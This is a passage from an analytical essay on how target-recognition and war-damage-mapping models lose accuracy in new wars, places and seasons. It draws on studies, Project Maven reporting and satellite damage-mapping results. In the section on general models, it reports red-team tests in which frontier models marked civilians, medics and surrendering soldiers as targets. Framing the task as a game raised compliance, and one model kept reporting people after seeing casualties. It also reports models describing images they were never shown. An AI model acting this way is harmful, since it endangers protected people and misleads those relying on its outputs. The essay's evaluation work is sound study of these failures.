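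Geirhos, D'Amour and their colleagues studied networks that are small by current standards. Developers now often start from a large model pretrained on millions or billions of images, which might have taught it to ignore accidental cues. Shaya tested this with SARATR-X, a model pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It scored the same as the network pretrained on photographs when shown whole MSTAR images, but about six points higher, at 79.2%, when the vehicle was removed, so it was better at identifying the vehicle from the ground alone. Shaya suggests, but did not test, that pretraining on radar images teaches a model a lot about the texture of terrain.

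The largest comparison is of vision-language models, which learn from pairs of images and captions. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 of them, partly on a task close to the military one. Each picture in that task shows an urban car (such as a sedan) or a country car (such as a pickup), pasted onto a town or country background next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. The score is the model's accuracy on the worst of the eight combinations of car, background and object, typically one where both the background and the object match the other type of car.

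Larger models did better on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. On the worst combination of cars, size had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.05). The amount of training data still helped (a correlation of 0.41), and so did filtering it. Models trained on about two billion carefully filtered images averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for those trained on a similar number of unfiltered ones. Three models with ImageNet scores between 83% and 85% scored 31%, 74% and 86% on the worst combination, so a buyer could not have told from their ImageNet scores which one to avoid.

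Models that can discuss images also take shortcuts. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models of the time on images of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. All five had answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly, but they counted correctly only 17% of the time on the altered ones, usually giving the normal number instead. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points. This matters for vehicle recognition because analysts also tell similar vehicles apart by small counts, such as the number of road wheels.

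Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, found 124 misleading associations of this kind, such as linking ski poles with skiing even when the person in the picture is walking. All 15 models they tested did far worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. The researchers picked the questions from GPT-4o's mistakes, so the gap is larger than it would be in a random sample. The problem is at least partly correctable. Training one model on invented examples of some associations raised its accuracy on others from 35% to 78%, though its overall performance fell.

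A model may not need the images to score well on a visual benchmark. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models the questions from six visual benchmarks without the images. The models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average, and often described images they had not been given. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without seeing any X-rays, it beat radiologists by more than ten percent on average on held-out questions. An army testing a decision-support system could similarly overrate it if the wording of the test questions gives away the answers.

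Text models also learn accidental associations. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined three versions of one language model, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, given substantially the same final training. All three had picked up quirks of the data, such as giving short answers in Malay and Indonesian, though the smallest was the most consistently affected. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that such associations cause language models to make consistent, confident errors that standard detectors miss, and that larger models make these errors too.

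Newer, stronger models than the ones in these experiments may well make fewer of these particular mistakes. But so far, increasing size alone has not helped much, while more varied and better-selected data have. An army could reasonably start with a large pretrained model, but fine-tuning it on footage from one war can teach it shortcuts specific to that war.

### What could serve as a shortcut in combat footage?

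The possibilities below are hypotheses about combat footage. The evidence for them comes from other kinds of images.

If most pictures of one vehicle type come from a single summer offensive, a detector might associate the vehicle with green fields and miss it in snow. Liang and Zou (2022) measured a similar effect with pets in *MetaShift*. They trained classifiers to tell cats from dogs, using pictures of cats on sofas and beds and dogs in various settings, then tested them on dogs on shelves. As the dogs' training settings became less like the test setting, accuracy fell from 84% to 24%, although the number of training images stayed the same. Accuracy of 24% is worse than guessing, which suggests that the classifier was using the indoor setting as a sign of a cat.

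A model could also rely on camera overlays. Drone video often shows a crosshair, a battery reading or a unit's logo, and these can reveal which kind of drone was filming. If strike drones mostly film military vehicles and reconnaissance drones film everything, a crosshair predicts the label "military vehicle". The hospital token worked the same way, and *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* mentions an older type of image classifier that recognized horses by the copyright watermarks on their photographs. A neural network trained on the same photographs used the horse itself, so a visible overlay doesn't always become a shortcut.

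Unit markings can help a model identify military vehicles in one war but may be useless in the next. In 2022, many Russian military vehicles carried a large white Z or V. A model that relied on the letters could miss an unmarked vehicle or one from another army. It could also mistake a civilian car for a military vehicle, because some civilians in Russia put a Z on their own cars.

The most serious possibility is that the archive contains mainly what somebody decided to attack. D'Amour and colleagues describe a medical parallel in which a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, which may have been based on information that was not in the picture. Strike footage also reflects the judgement of pilots. A pilot may have watched a pickup unload ammunition for ten minutes before attacking,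 while the archived frames show only a pickup.

Suppose half the pickups near a front are military, and pilots attack 80% of the military ones and, by mistake, 5% of the civilian ones. If the archive includes only attacks, about 94% of the pickups in it are military. A model trained on the archive would learn that a pickup is almost certainly military, although only half of those near the front are. It would make this error even in the same war and on the same day. Reconnaissance footage should be less distorted, because it includes much that nobody attacks, but commanders still send drones where they expect to find the enemy.

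A model can also learn to rely on viewing angle if the training data shows only some types of vehicle from a given angle. Shaya trained networks on radar images of all 40 vehicle types taken from a low angle, plus images of 30 of those types from a steep one. The networks correctly identified 9% of steep-angle images of the other ten types, compared with 22% when no type had steep images in training. About nine times in ten, they named one of the 30 types they had seen from that angle. If attack drones film enemy vehicles from steeply above, while the archive shows ambulances and buses only from the side, a detector could learn to treat the steep view as a sign of the enemy.

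## How well do target-recognition models work in new surroundings?

The shortcuts suggested above for combat footage are still hypotheses, but researchers and armies have measured how recognition models perform in new surroundings. Most of these tests change the place, season or camera. Only Project Maven, an American targeting programme, has a public record of moving from one war to another, and that record comes from journalists rather than published experiments.

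A model may score low in new surroundings because the pictures are unfamiliar to it, or because they are hard for any model, for example when the vehicles are distant or half hidden by fog. To tell which, a tester needs a second model that was trained in the new surroundings. If both models do badly, the pictures are hard, but if only the first does, the cause is the change of surroundings. Testers seldom make this comparison, usually because they have too few labelled pictures from the new surroundings to train a second model.

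### Three videos from Ukraine

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Dutch research institute TNO, tested a general vision-language model on 289 pictures of vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The researchers labelled each vehicle by function, for example as a military truck, an armoured personnel carrier or self-propelled artillery. The model classifies a picture by finding the written description that fits it best, and it was used zero-shot, with no further training for the task. It classified 81% of the vehicles correctly in the first video, 45% in the second and 88% in the third.

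The second video is visibly lower in quality, which may explain most of the gap. The team also reported accuracy for groups of similar pictures, and those figures imply about 78% for the whole set. In one group of 57 pictures, almost all of them frames from the second video, the model got 44% right. Someone who knew only the average would therefore greatly overestimate the model's accuracy on footage like that. The sample is small, however. The margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way if the 57 pictures were independent, and it is larger in practice because neighbouring frames of one video are far from independent.

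The same team looked at how the model represents pictures internally. The model turns each picture into a long list of numbers, and the lists are close together for pictures it treats as similar. Photographs of dogs were grouped by breed, but pictures of the Ukrainian vehicles were grouped more by which video they came from than by type of vehicle. Alblas and colleagues suggest that this is because military vehicles are rare in the web pictures such models learn from, and because the surroundings in the military footage vary little. A developer who fine-tuned this model on a few videos would start from a representation in which the scene is easier to read than the vehicle, so the model could easily learn to rely on the surroundings to identify the vehicle.

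All three videos come from one war, and the model had not trained on data from any other, so the test measures how much accuracy varies within a war. If accuracy can differ by 43 points between two videos of the same war, a test in a new war needs many videos before anyone can attribute a low score to the war itself.

### Ready-made detectors on military vehicles

In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested whether an army could use detectors trained on civilian pictures, without collecting any war footage. They ran eight families of publicly available detectors on 3,316 frames from STORE, a new European military dataset. Only the project's partners can use STORE, so none of the detectors could have been trained on it. Drones filmed part of it at a military site in France, and cameras on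 the ground filmed the rest near Kongsberg in Norway, partly in snow. The vehicles include Soviet-designed types such as the T-72 tank and the BMP-1 infantry fighting vehicle, along with civilian cars and vans.

The team scored the detectors by average precision, which reflects both the share of objects a detector finds and the share of its detections that are real. A detection counts only if the overlap between its box and the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The best detector scored 29.3% out of a possible 100%. On a stricter measure that averages scores across tighter overlap requirements, no detector reached 10% for objects seen from the air that were smaller than about 32 by 32 pixels. Vehicles filmed by high-flying reconnaissance drones are often that small.

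Liezenga and colleagues also fine-tuned each detector on VisDrone, a large set of labelled drone footage from Chinese cities and suburbs. Average precision changed as follows for three of them:

| Detector | From the air, as released | From the air, after fine-tuning | From the ground, as released | From the ground, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR (medium) | 17.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% | 18.9% |
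| D-FINE | 16.9% | 23.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
| YOLO11 | 13.3% | 18.8% | 26.7% | 10.6% |

Training on footage of Chinese traffic helped the detectors find tanks in France, because they learned what vehicles look like from above. It also made them worse on ground-level pictures. An army that fine-tunes a general detector on Ukrainian drone video could likewise get better results from drones and worse results from cameras mounted on vehicles.

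Some of the low scores overstate the problem. Annotators included the gun barrel in their boxes around tanks, so a detector that finds the tank but leaves out the barrel can fail the overlap test. But the task was easier than a military one in one way, because the team merged all vehicles into a single class, so even a detector with a perfect score would not distinguish a tank from a delivery van.

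Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military data is still crucial. That is probably right, but they trained no detector on STORE, so they can't separate the effect of unfamiliar pictures from that of hard ones. All the aerial footage is from France and all the ground footage is from Norway, so they also can't separate the effect of the viewpoint from that of the place or the snow. The test covers new places, new cameras and a new type of object, but there was no fighting at either site.

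A study can use several kinds of imagery without testing how well a model trained on one kind works on another. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, took 1,700 labelled drone pictures of soldiers, tanks and other military objects and made four versions of them: greyscale, thermal, night vision and lightly fogged. They trained a separate detector on each version and tested it on the same version. The scores ranged from 60% to 70%, but they don't show how well a detector works in fog or darkness if it was trained without them. The thermal pictures are also recoloured daylight photographs, so a tank with a hot engine looks the same as one with a cold engine. To measure the effect of a change in conditions, the team would have had to test each detector on the other three versions, ideally with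 real thermal footage.

### The same mines in Italy and the United States

Landmines suit such a test because a factory-made mine looks much the same in any country. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 detectors on pictures of realistic replicas of two types, the PFM-1 "butterfly" and the PMA-2 "starfish", lying on the surface. The researchers trained the detectors on about 23,000 pictures taken in Italy on grass and gravel, then tested them on other Italian pictures and on 4,436 pictures from the United States. The American pictures differed in vegetation, slope, camera angle and distance, and to some extent in the size and colour of the replicas.

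The best average precision was 90.8% on the Italian pictures and 79.9% on the American ones. Different detectors achieved these scores, so the 11-point gap does not show how much any single detector lost. The change in ranking matters more to a buyer, because someone who chose the best detector on the Italian pictures would have passed over the one that did best on the American ones. Even that detector found only 67.5% of the American mines at the reported setting. A search team that relied on it alone would have missed nearly a third of them, which is why Lekhak and colleagues present such detectors as support for surveys and not as a replacement for clearance.

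The American test was easier than the Italian one in that about 81% of its pictures contain a mine, compared with 27%. A real survey flight would photograph mostly empty ground, so a larger share of its alarms would be false.

Labelling errors in the test data made the detectors look worse than they were. In the original version of the dataset, the American labels swapped the numbers for the two mine types, so a detector that found a butterfly mine and named it correctly got no credit. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the numbers, the average score of one family of detectors on the American pictures rose by about 25 points, although the predictions had not changed. Anyone who trusted the earlier scores would have blamed the new landscape for the effect of a clerical mistake. Missing and misplaced boxes had also lowered the Italian scores by 15 to 20 points. Armies that label footage from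 a new war in a hurry will make similar errors, which can make a model look worse than it is or, if annotators copy the model's own mistakes, better.

A detector's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how strictly its developers separate the test data from the training data. In an earlier experiment that Lekhak and colleagues cite, Baur and colleagues trained a detector on drone pictures of butterfly mines. It was 99.3% accurate on a test set that was only partly separate from the training data, and 71.5% accurate on one that was completely separate. The researchers had only 183 image crops, so the exact figures matter less than the size of the difference. Both tests used the same type of mine, and the two test sets did not come from different wars.

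### An Air Force program that was "confidently wrong"

A US Air Force test from 2021 is the best-known military case of a model whose confidence stayed high while its accuracy collapsed.

The Air Force first gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well under perfect conditions, but its performance plunged after a subtle change. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, said the program was correct about 25% of the time while its own confidence was 90%. He called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data, not the algorithm.

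An operator who trusted the program's confidence scores would have expected one answer in ten to be wrong, but more than seven in ten were. The usual remedy for false alarms is to raise the confidence needed for an alert, but this does not help much when the wrong answers also score 0.9.

Simpson gave round numbers in a talk, and the Air Force published neither the number of pictures nor the method. Air Force Times wrote in 2026 that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", but Defense One described a test of an experimental program. The case therefore shows only that a military model's confidence stopped matching its accuracy after a small change in conditions, well short of a new war. It can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because programs whose confidence matched their accuracy are less likely to be discussed publicly.

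### Project Maven moves to new wars

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision to its drone video because analysts could not keep up with the footage, most of it from US wars in the Middle East, Afghanistan and Somalia. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) reports that the models were first trained on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia.

The models were weak at first, even in familiar surroundings. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), Jakub Kraus's review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. A later version helped in some operations and once detected a person hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

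Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said in a Wire China interview, *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* (2026), that target-recognition models became good enough in the desert over time. When the Americans used them in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. The models lost most of their usefulness in the new surroundings, even without a new war.

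In Ukraine in 2022, Manson told The Wire China, the models failed to recognize tanks and could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they were no use for assessing damage. They also missed objects in snow. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had their suppliers retrain the models on them, after which the scores began to recover.

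This is the closest thing on public record to a test of models from one war in another. Retraining the models on pictures from Ukraine improved their performance, which suggests that much of the loss came from unfamiliar vehicles and scenery. Retraining would have done little if the pictures had simply been too hard for the software of the time. The improvement also suggests that what the models had learned about vehicles in the desert helped them little in recognising Russian armour, which is unsurprising because the insurgents they had been used to watch had few tanks.

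Retraining the models took time in the weeks when the need was greatest. According to Kraus, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing "points of interest" to Ukraine by May 2022, after working through early technical problems. It once passed 267 in a day. The delay was therefore at most about three months, which is fast for military software. But Russia's attempt to take Kyiv had already failed by then, and the same delay would be too long in a war decided in its first month.

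Manson's account has the weaknesses of any account based on interviews. The scores have no published definition, so a "detection score" of 30% might mean the models found 30% of the tanks, or that 30% of their detections were correct. The enemy, equipment, landscape and season all changed together, and the mix of drone and satellite pictures probably did too, so no one can say how much each change affected the scores.

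Bloomberg published more exact figures in 2024. As The Kyiv Independent summarized them, soldiers identified a tank correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, dropping to 30% in snow. This drop is between seasons in the same war. It probably occurs partly because the snowy pictures were unfamiliar to Maven and partly because they were harder, since a white tank in a snowy field is hard for people to identify too. The soldiers' figure appears to cover all conditions, so it doesn't show how much worse they did in snow. Manson had also written about Maven for Bloomberg, so these figures and those in her interview may come from the same people and should not count as independent confirmation.

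More recent evidence is thin and mixed. In 2023, the Pentagon began a large effort to photograph Chinese vessels and train models on them before any war starts. In a demonstration to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a model recognized a Chinese destroyer. According to Manson, accuracy is still below what anyone involved wants despite an enormous amount of data, and a drop of sea spray can interrupt tracking on a boat with a single camera. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. Ukraine's defence ministry reports 70% for its own detection system. The two figures may cover different systems and rest on different counts of targets, but such a wide gap on a single front shows that one accuracy figure is weak evidence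 of how well these systems work.

A correct detection can also lead to a wrong strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi identifies the men inside as farm workers going home from an olive press. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The Pentagon rejected his claim. The model had correctly detected a vehicle, but its score did not cover who was inside, which is the part of the judgement most likely to change from one war to another.

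### General models and protected people

A general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT was trained on pictures and text from all over the world, so it should depend less on the scenery of one war. Its training might also cover what an ambulance is and the rule against attacking one. The American evaluation company Vals AI tested whether such models would act on that information.

For Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov built a 3D computer scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with trenches, villages, armoured vehicles, soldiers, medics, journalists and civilians. They gave models almost 200 views of it, imitating those from attack, bomber and observation drones, and asked them to mark the targets. Some other tests used real pictures. The models often marked civilians, ambulances, and soldiers who were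 surrendering or too badly hurt to fight as targets.

Militarnyi's *AI Against the Rules of War* (2026) reports how often two of the 14 models marked targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71% of its responses and GPT-6 Astra in 6%. Describing the same task to the models as a game raised Claude's figure to 75% and GPT-6 Astra's to 92%. GPT-6 Astra's 6% mostly reflects refusals, since calling the task a game would not have made the model better at recognizing soldiers. The rates also don't measure errors, since many of the marked targets were presumably soldiers or tanks. Vals AI states that it did not specifically evaluate targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of armed conflict.

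In a second task, models reported whether people were visible in pictures from an observation drone. A strike followed each positive report, and the models then saw pictures of the dead and wounded. Most kept reporting people. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote in its reasoning that the picture looked like a scene with casualties, but still reported the people in it. At least in that case, the model had recognized what the picture showed, and the mistake came afterward. Training on more footage from more wars would not correct this kind of failure.

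The third task used real satellite images of Minab in southern Iran, where an elementary school stands next to a military complex. An American strike on 28 February 2026 hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Many of the models marked the school as a target, probably because a school in an old barracks looks like a barracks from above. The building stood inside the military compound until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Air Force Times. This is concept shift within one place, because the building's correct label changed after the wall went up but its roof looked the same. Former military officials have blamed the strike itself on outdated records that people maintained, not on AI.

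The drone test is set entirely in one imaginary part of Ukraine, so it cannot show whether general models do worse in one war than in another. It does weaken the hope that a model with broad training will protect civilians by default. Newer models might refuse more often or mark targets more carefully, but an army that wants targets marked will have the refusals removed. Nobody has published results, for any war, on how well a model then distinguishes a medic from a rifleman.

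### How much carries over to models trained in Ukraine?

Maven's experience makes a large initial drop in performance plausible in a new war, but it does not predict how large the drop would be for a detector trained on Avengers data. Current detectors are better than those of 2022, and the Ukrainian frames cover several winters and a great many tanks. If an army next faced T-72s in a snowy forest, conditions would be much closer to the detector's training data than they were when the Americans used models trained on data from Somalia. If it fought unfamiliar vehicles in a jungle, the mismatch would be about as large as the Americans faced.

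Existing footage could easily answer part of this question. The STORE footage from France and Norway contains T-72s, BMP-1s and 2S1 howitzers, all of which are also used in Ukraine. A partner with access to both the STORE and Ukrainian collections could run a detector trained on Ukrainian data on the STORE frames and measure how much accuracy it loses when the place changes but the vehicle types stay the same. The German companies in the STORE project are well placed to do this because Germany already has a data partnership with Ukraine. A large loss of accuracy would be reason enough not to field the detector elsewhere without retraining. Even if accuracy held up, the test would not show how the detector copes with another army's vehicles or with civilians.

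Even a good score on still images measures only part of how a model performs in use. In a targeting cell, thousands of outputs can arrive faster than anyone can examine them, so Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for testing the whole system of model, screen, operators and command. Kraus recounts that an officer in Manson's book describes rapidly agreeing with the algorithm's suggestions: "Accept. Accept. Accept." An operator working at that pace will pass on nearly every error the model makes, and is unlikely to slow down when the model makes more errors in a new war unless someone has measured the drop in accuracy and reported it.

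## Do models that map war damage work in another war?

Damage mapping is the best area for a direct test because public data exist for several wars. Analysts at UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, have marked damaged buildings in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine and Gaza by comparing sharp satellite images from before and after the fighting. In *Open Access Battle Damage Detection via Pixel-Wise T-Test on Sentinel-1 Imagery*, Ballinger (2024) matched these marks to the outlines of 633,199 buildings in 12 cities across the four places. A researcher could use this collection to train a model on all the wars but one and test it on the one left out.

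Very few published studies test whether a model trained on damage from one war works in another. Most train and test within one war, or apply a model built for natural disasters to a war. The study closest to a direct test takes a single number, a cut-off, from one war and applies it to another.

The UN analysts who label the damage see buildings from almost straight above, so they can miss damage to the walls, and nobody has checked most of their labels on the ground. The scores below therefore measure how well a model agrees with the analysts.

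### Six cities in Syria

In *Monitoring War Destruction from Space Using Machine Learning*, Mueller, Groeger and colleagues (2021) divided images of six Syrian cities into patches about 32 metres across. Their neural network compared pre-war and later images of each patch and scored how likely the patch was to contain a destroyed building. A second model then adjusted the score using neighbouring patches and images from other dates.

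The measure of performance was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen destroyed patch higher than a randomly chosen intact one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC was 0.91 for all six cities together, and for individual cities it ranged from 0.80 in Deir ez-Zor to about 0.92 in Aleppo.

An earlier version, *Monitoring War Destruction from Space* (Mueller, Hersh and colleagues, 2020), concluded that the method "generalizes well across Syrian cities". But the team pooled patches from all six cities, trained on 70% of them and tested on the rest, so no city was new to the model. Two patches of the same ruined street could also be split between the training and test sets. The result shows at most that a model can transfer between neighbourhoods in one war.

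The team also trained a model on Aleppo alone. Ballinger reports that its AUC in Raqqa was 0.58, compared with 0.87 for the model trained on part of Raqqa, and that it averaged 0.7 across the cities outside its training data. Aleppo supplied 72% of all the labelled patches and about 58% of the destroyed ones, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the low scores. Raqqa supplied only about 4% of the destroyed patches. The model did little better than chance in Raqqa even though the country, the war, and the kind of images and labels were the same. Andre Groeger, one of the researchers, told Tech Monitor that a different conflict would add new architecture, geography and weapons, which makes the task "much more challenging".

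Label shift also causes problems, even when the AUC stays high. The AUC was about 0.9 in both Hama and Daraa, but average precision, which false alarms pull down, was 68% in Hama and 12% in Daraa. Much of the difference arises because destruction was rarer in Daraa, where only 1% of the labelled patches contained a destroyed building, compared with nearly 4% in Hama. An aid agency that judged the model by its results in Hama would have trusted it far too much in Daraa.

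### From natural disasters to Mariupol

Far more labelled images exist of damage from natural disasters than from wars. The main disaster collection, xBD, covers more than 800,000 buildings and 19 disasters. *Building Damage Assessment in Conflict Zones* (Risso, Goffi and colleagues, 2024) tests four networks on Mariupol, the Ukrainian city that Russia besieged in 2022. The networks came from the winning entry in a competition based on xBD.

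The researchers used one satellite image from July 2021 and one from August 2022, covering the worst-hit 16 square kilometres of Mariupol. UN data and civil engineers provided damage labels for 6,310 buildings. The researchers gave the networks building outlines from a public map, so the networks only had to assess the damage. They first ran the networks without any training on Mariupol (zero-shot), then retrained them on data from the city.

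The main score was F1, which for each class of damage is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. Many false alarms or many misses will both pull the score down. The three-class score is essentially the average of the F1 scores for undamaged buildings, moderately damaged ones, and severely damaged or destroyed ones. Risso and colleagues treat 33% as the level of guessing. The scores before and after retraining were:

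| Network | Three-class F1 | Undamaged | Moderate damage | Severe or destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 38% → 59% | 42% → 54% | 31% → 72% | 44% → 54% |
| DualPathNet | 39% → 55% | 43% → 45% | 32% → 72% | 43% → 56% |
| SEResNeXt | 47% → 46% | 51% → 57% | 42% → 70% | 49% → 30% |
| SENet | 43% → 42% | 42% → 40% | 42% → 67% | 46% → 32% |

ResNet, the smallest network, improved the most. SENet, the largest, gained nothing overall because it got much better at moderate damage but worse at everything else. Risso and colleagues suggest it overfitted, meaning it learned details of the small training set that did not hold elsewhere in the city.

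They attribute the general pattern to how buildings look. An undamaged building looks much the same after an earthquake as in a war, so disaster training was already adequate for that class. War damage looks different from disaster damage, so the networks had to learn its grades afresh. Results on a simpler task support this. When ResNet only had to classify buildings as damaged or undamaged, its F1 for damaged buildings was 85% both before and after retraining. Before retraining, it could already detect damage in Mariupol but could not grade its severity.

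The two datasets differ in more than the cause of the damage. The Mariupol images came from a different company's satellites and were sharper, at 0.5 metres per pixel instead of 0.8. The Mariupol labels also use "moderate" and "severe" damage in place of xBD's "minor" and "major". Part of ResNet's 41-point gain on moderate damage may come from learning what the Mariupol labellers counted as moderate.

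A small amount of local data helped ResNet more than a huge amount of disaster data. The model scored 56% when the team trained it from scratch on a few thousand buildings in Mariupol, and training it on the disaster images as well added only three points.

None of this tests a model in a second war. Risso and colleagues divided Mariupol into quarters and tested on each one after training on the other three. All four quarters appear in the same pair of images, under the same light, and were damaged in the same siege. The 59% is therefore an estimate for the rest of Mariupol, and the retrained network might do much worse in Gaza or Aleppo.

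### Holding out whole disasters

Disaster researchers have tested how well damage-mapping models work on new disasters, but the equivalent test is missing for wars. A 2026 competition scored teams' models for mapping damaged buildings, first on held-out images from familiar disasters and then on two new disasters. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (2026) reports that every team scored far lower on the new disasters, and that the first-round winner's score fell from 0.513 to 0.069. The rank correlation between the two rounds was only 0.35, so the first round was a poor guide to which model to choose for the second.

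The two new disasters may also have been harder to map. But the second-place team had seen a similar drop in its own checks, where its score fell from 0.267 with an ordinary split of the data to 0.148 when it held out a whole disaster.

*BRIGHT* (2025), which introduced a dataset of radar and optical images of disasters, suggests why generalizing between events is difficult. Fires, floods and earthquakes leave very different patterns in radar images. Even the same type of disaster can look different in another place, possibly because of street layout, building materials or radar angle. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), a review from October, still describes generalization between events as challenging.

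These results may understate how well a model would transfer from one war to another, because two wars fought with shells and bombs should resemble each other more than a flood resembles a wildfire. But places would still differ, and Raqqa shows that those differences can be enough to make a model fail.

A more complex model can perform worse in a new disaster. In *The Potential of Copernicus Satellites for Disaster Response* (2025), a network called ChangeMamba did best on familiar disasters but generalized poorly to new ones, where a network with less capacity to memorize details did better. The researchers hypothesize that the smaller network worked more like ordinary change detection, which looks for any difference between two images and relies little on assumptions about what damage should look like.

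### A method with no training

The simplest method tested in several wars is Ballinger's pixel-wise T-test. It uses free images, with pixels 10 metres wide, from Sentinel-1, a European satellite whose radar passes through cloud. A collapsed building usually reflects radar more strongly or more weakly than it did before. For each pixel, the method averages the strength of the echo in about 30 images from the year before the fighting and in five images from the two months being assessed, then divides the difference by a measure of how much the echo normally varies. A change therefore has to be larger to stand out at a busy railway station, where the echo varies all the time, than at a quiet house.

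The method then averages the result over each building and flags the building if the average is above a cut-off. It needs no labels until someone chooses the cut-off. These are the results for seven of the 12 places:

| Place | Buildings damaged | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernihiv, Ukraine | 3% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Kharkiv, Ukraine | 1% | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Mariupol, Ukraine | 31% | 0.72 | 0.70 |
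| Gaza Strip | 34% | 0.81 | 0.64 |
| Raqqa, Syria | 45% | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Aleppo, Syria | 31% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Mosul, Iraq | 12% | 0.76 | 0.42 |

When the eight Ukrainian cities are scored separately, their AUCs average about 0.80, close to Gaza's 0.81 and not far above those for Raqqa and Mosul. The AUC varies more between the Ukrainian cities than between most of the wars. Ballinger gives an AUC of 0.88 for Ukraine as a whole, clearly higher than for the other wars, but pooling cities probably raises that figure because it then also reflects how well the method ranks buildings in ruined Mariupol above those in mostly intact Kharkiv.

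In Raqqa, the T-test scored 0.77, well above the 0.58 of the network trained on Aleppo but below the 0.87 of the network that had local labels. The comparison is rough because Ballinger scored whole buildings with any level of damage, while Mueller and colleagues scored patches with a destroyed building. It is still the best evidence from a war that a simple method can transfer better than a trained one. The network compared each place with only one earlier image and relied on patterns of destruction from Aleppo. The T-test uses multiple earlier images to measure how much each spot varies in normal times, so it adjusts to a new city without labels.

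The method's weakness is that it needs a quiet period for comparison. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the war in Gaza began abruptly, but the Syrian and Iraqi cities already had fighting during the comparison period. Ballinger thinks this probably explains the lower scores there. A war that builds up slowly could cause the same problem.

The F1 scores are also higher than a user in a new war should expect, because Ballinger chose each city's cut-off using that city's own labels. With one cut-off for all 12 places, F1 was 0.52. The method found 73% of the damaged buildings, but only 40% of the buildings it flagged were damaged. Ballinger chose that single cut-off, too, using labels from the places where the method was tested.

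### When training helps

Training a model still improves damage mapping within a war. Dietrich, Peters and colleagues (2024), in *An open-source tool for mapping war destruction at scale in Ukraine*, used the same radar images to train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on four areas, including Mariupol, and tested it on 14 others. Its F1 for damaged locations was 74.9%, compared with 68.4% for the T-test with a cut-off chosen for Ukraine.

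This is a stricter test than splitting one city into quarters, and it shows that some of what a model learns about damage in a few Ukrainian towns can hold in others. All 18 areas are in Ukraine, however. Dietrich and colleagues expect the method to adapt well to other regions if there are enough data for fine-tuning, but they had not tested this. Outside the towns, the model marked farmland as damaged because they had trained it only on built-up places, and they had to use building outlines to remove those errors.

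In Sudan, a model trained without images of war detected fires better than simpler methods did. *Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) describes a network trained on unlabeled satellite images of floods, fires and other natural disasters. The network learned to compress each small square of an image into 128 numbers and to rebuild the square from them. To find a fire, the researchers compressed images of the same square from before and after an attack and measured how far apart the two sets of numbers were.

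They tested this on five places in Sudan where other sources had confirmed fires in 2024. With standard four-colour images, the network's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.65 and 0.78. The best of three conventional change-detection methods scored between 0.50 and 0.67. The network's false alarms came mainly from ground that had burned earlier and from debris that looked charred.

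So simplicity alone does not decide how well a method transfers. The Sudan network had learned to describe the ground in general and had not been trained on examples of one war's damage, which may have helped it transfer. The test was favourable, though, because the team chose cloudless images of places with known fires, and fires would be much rarer in a search of all of Darfur.

### A cut-off from Mariupol, used in Gaza

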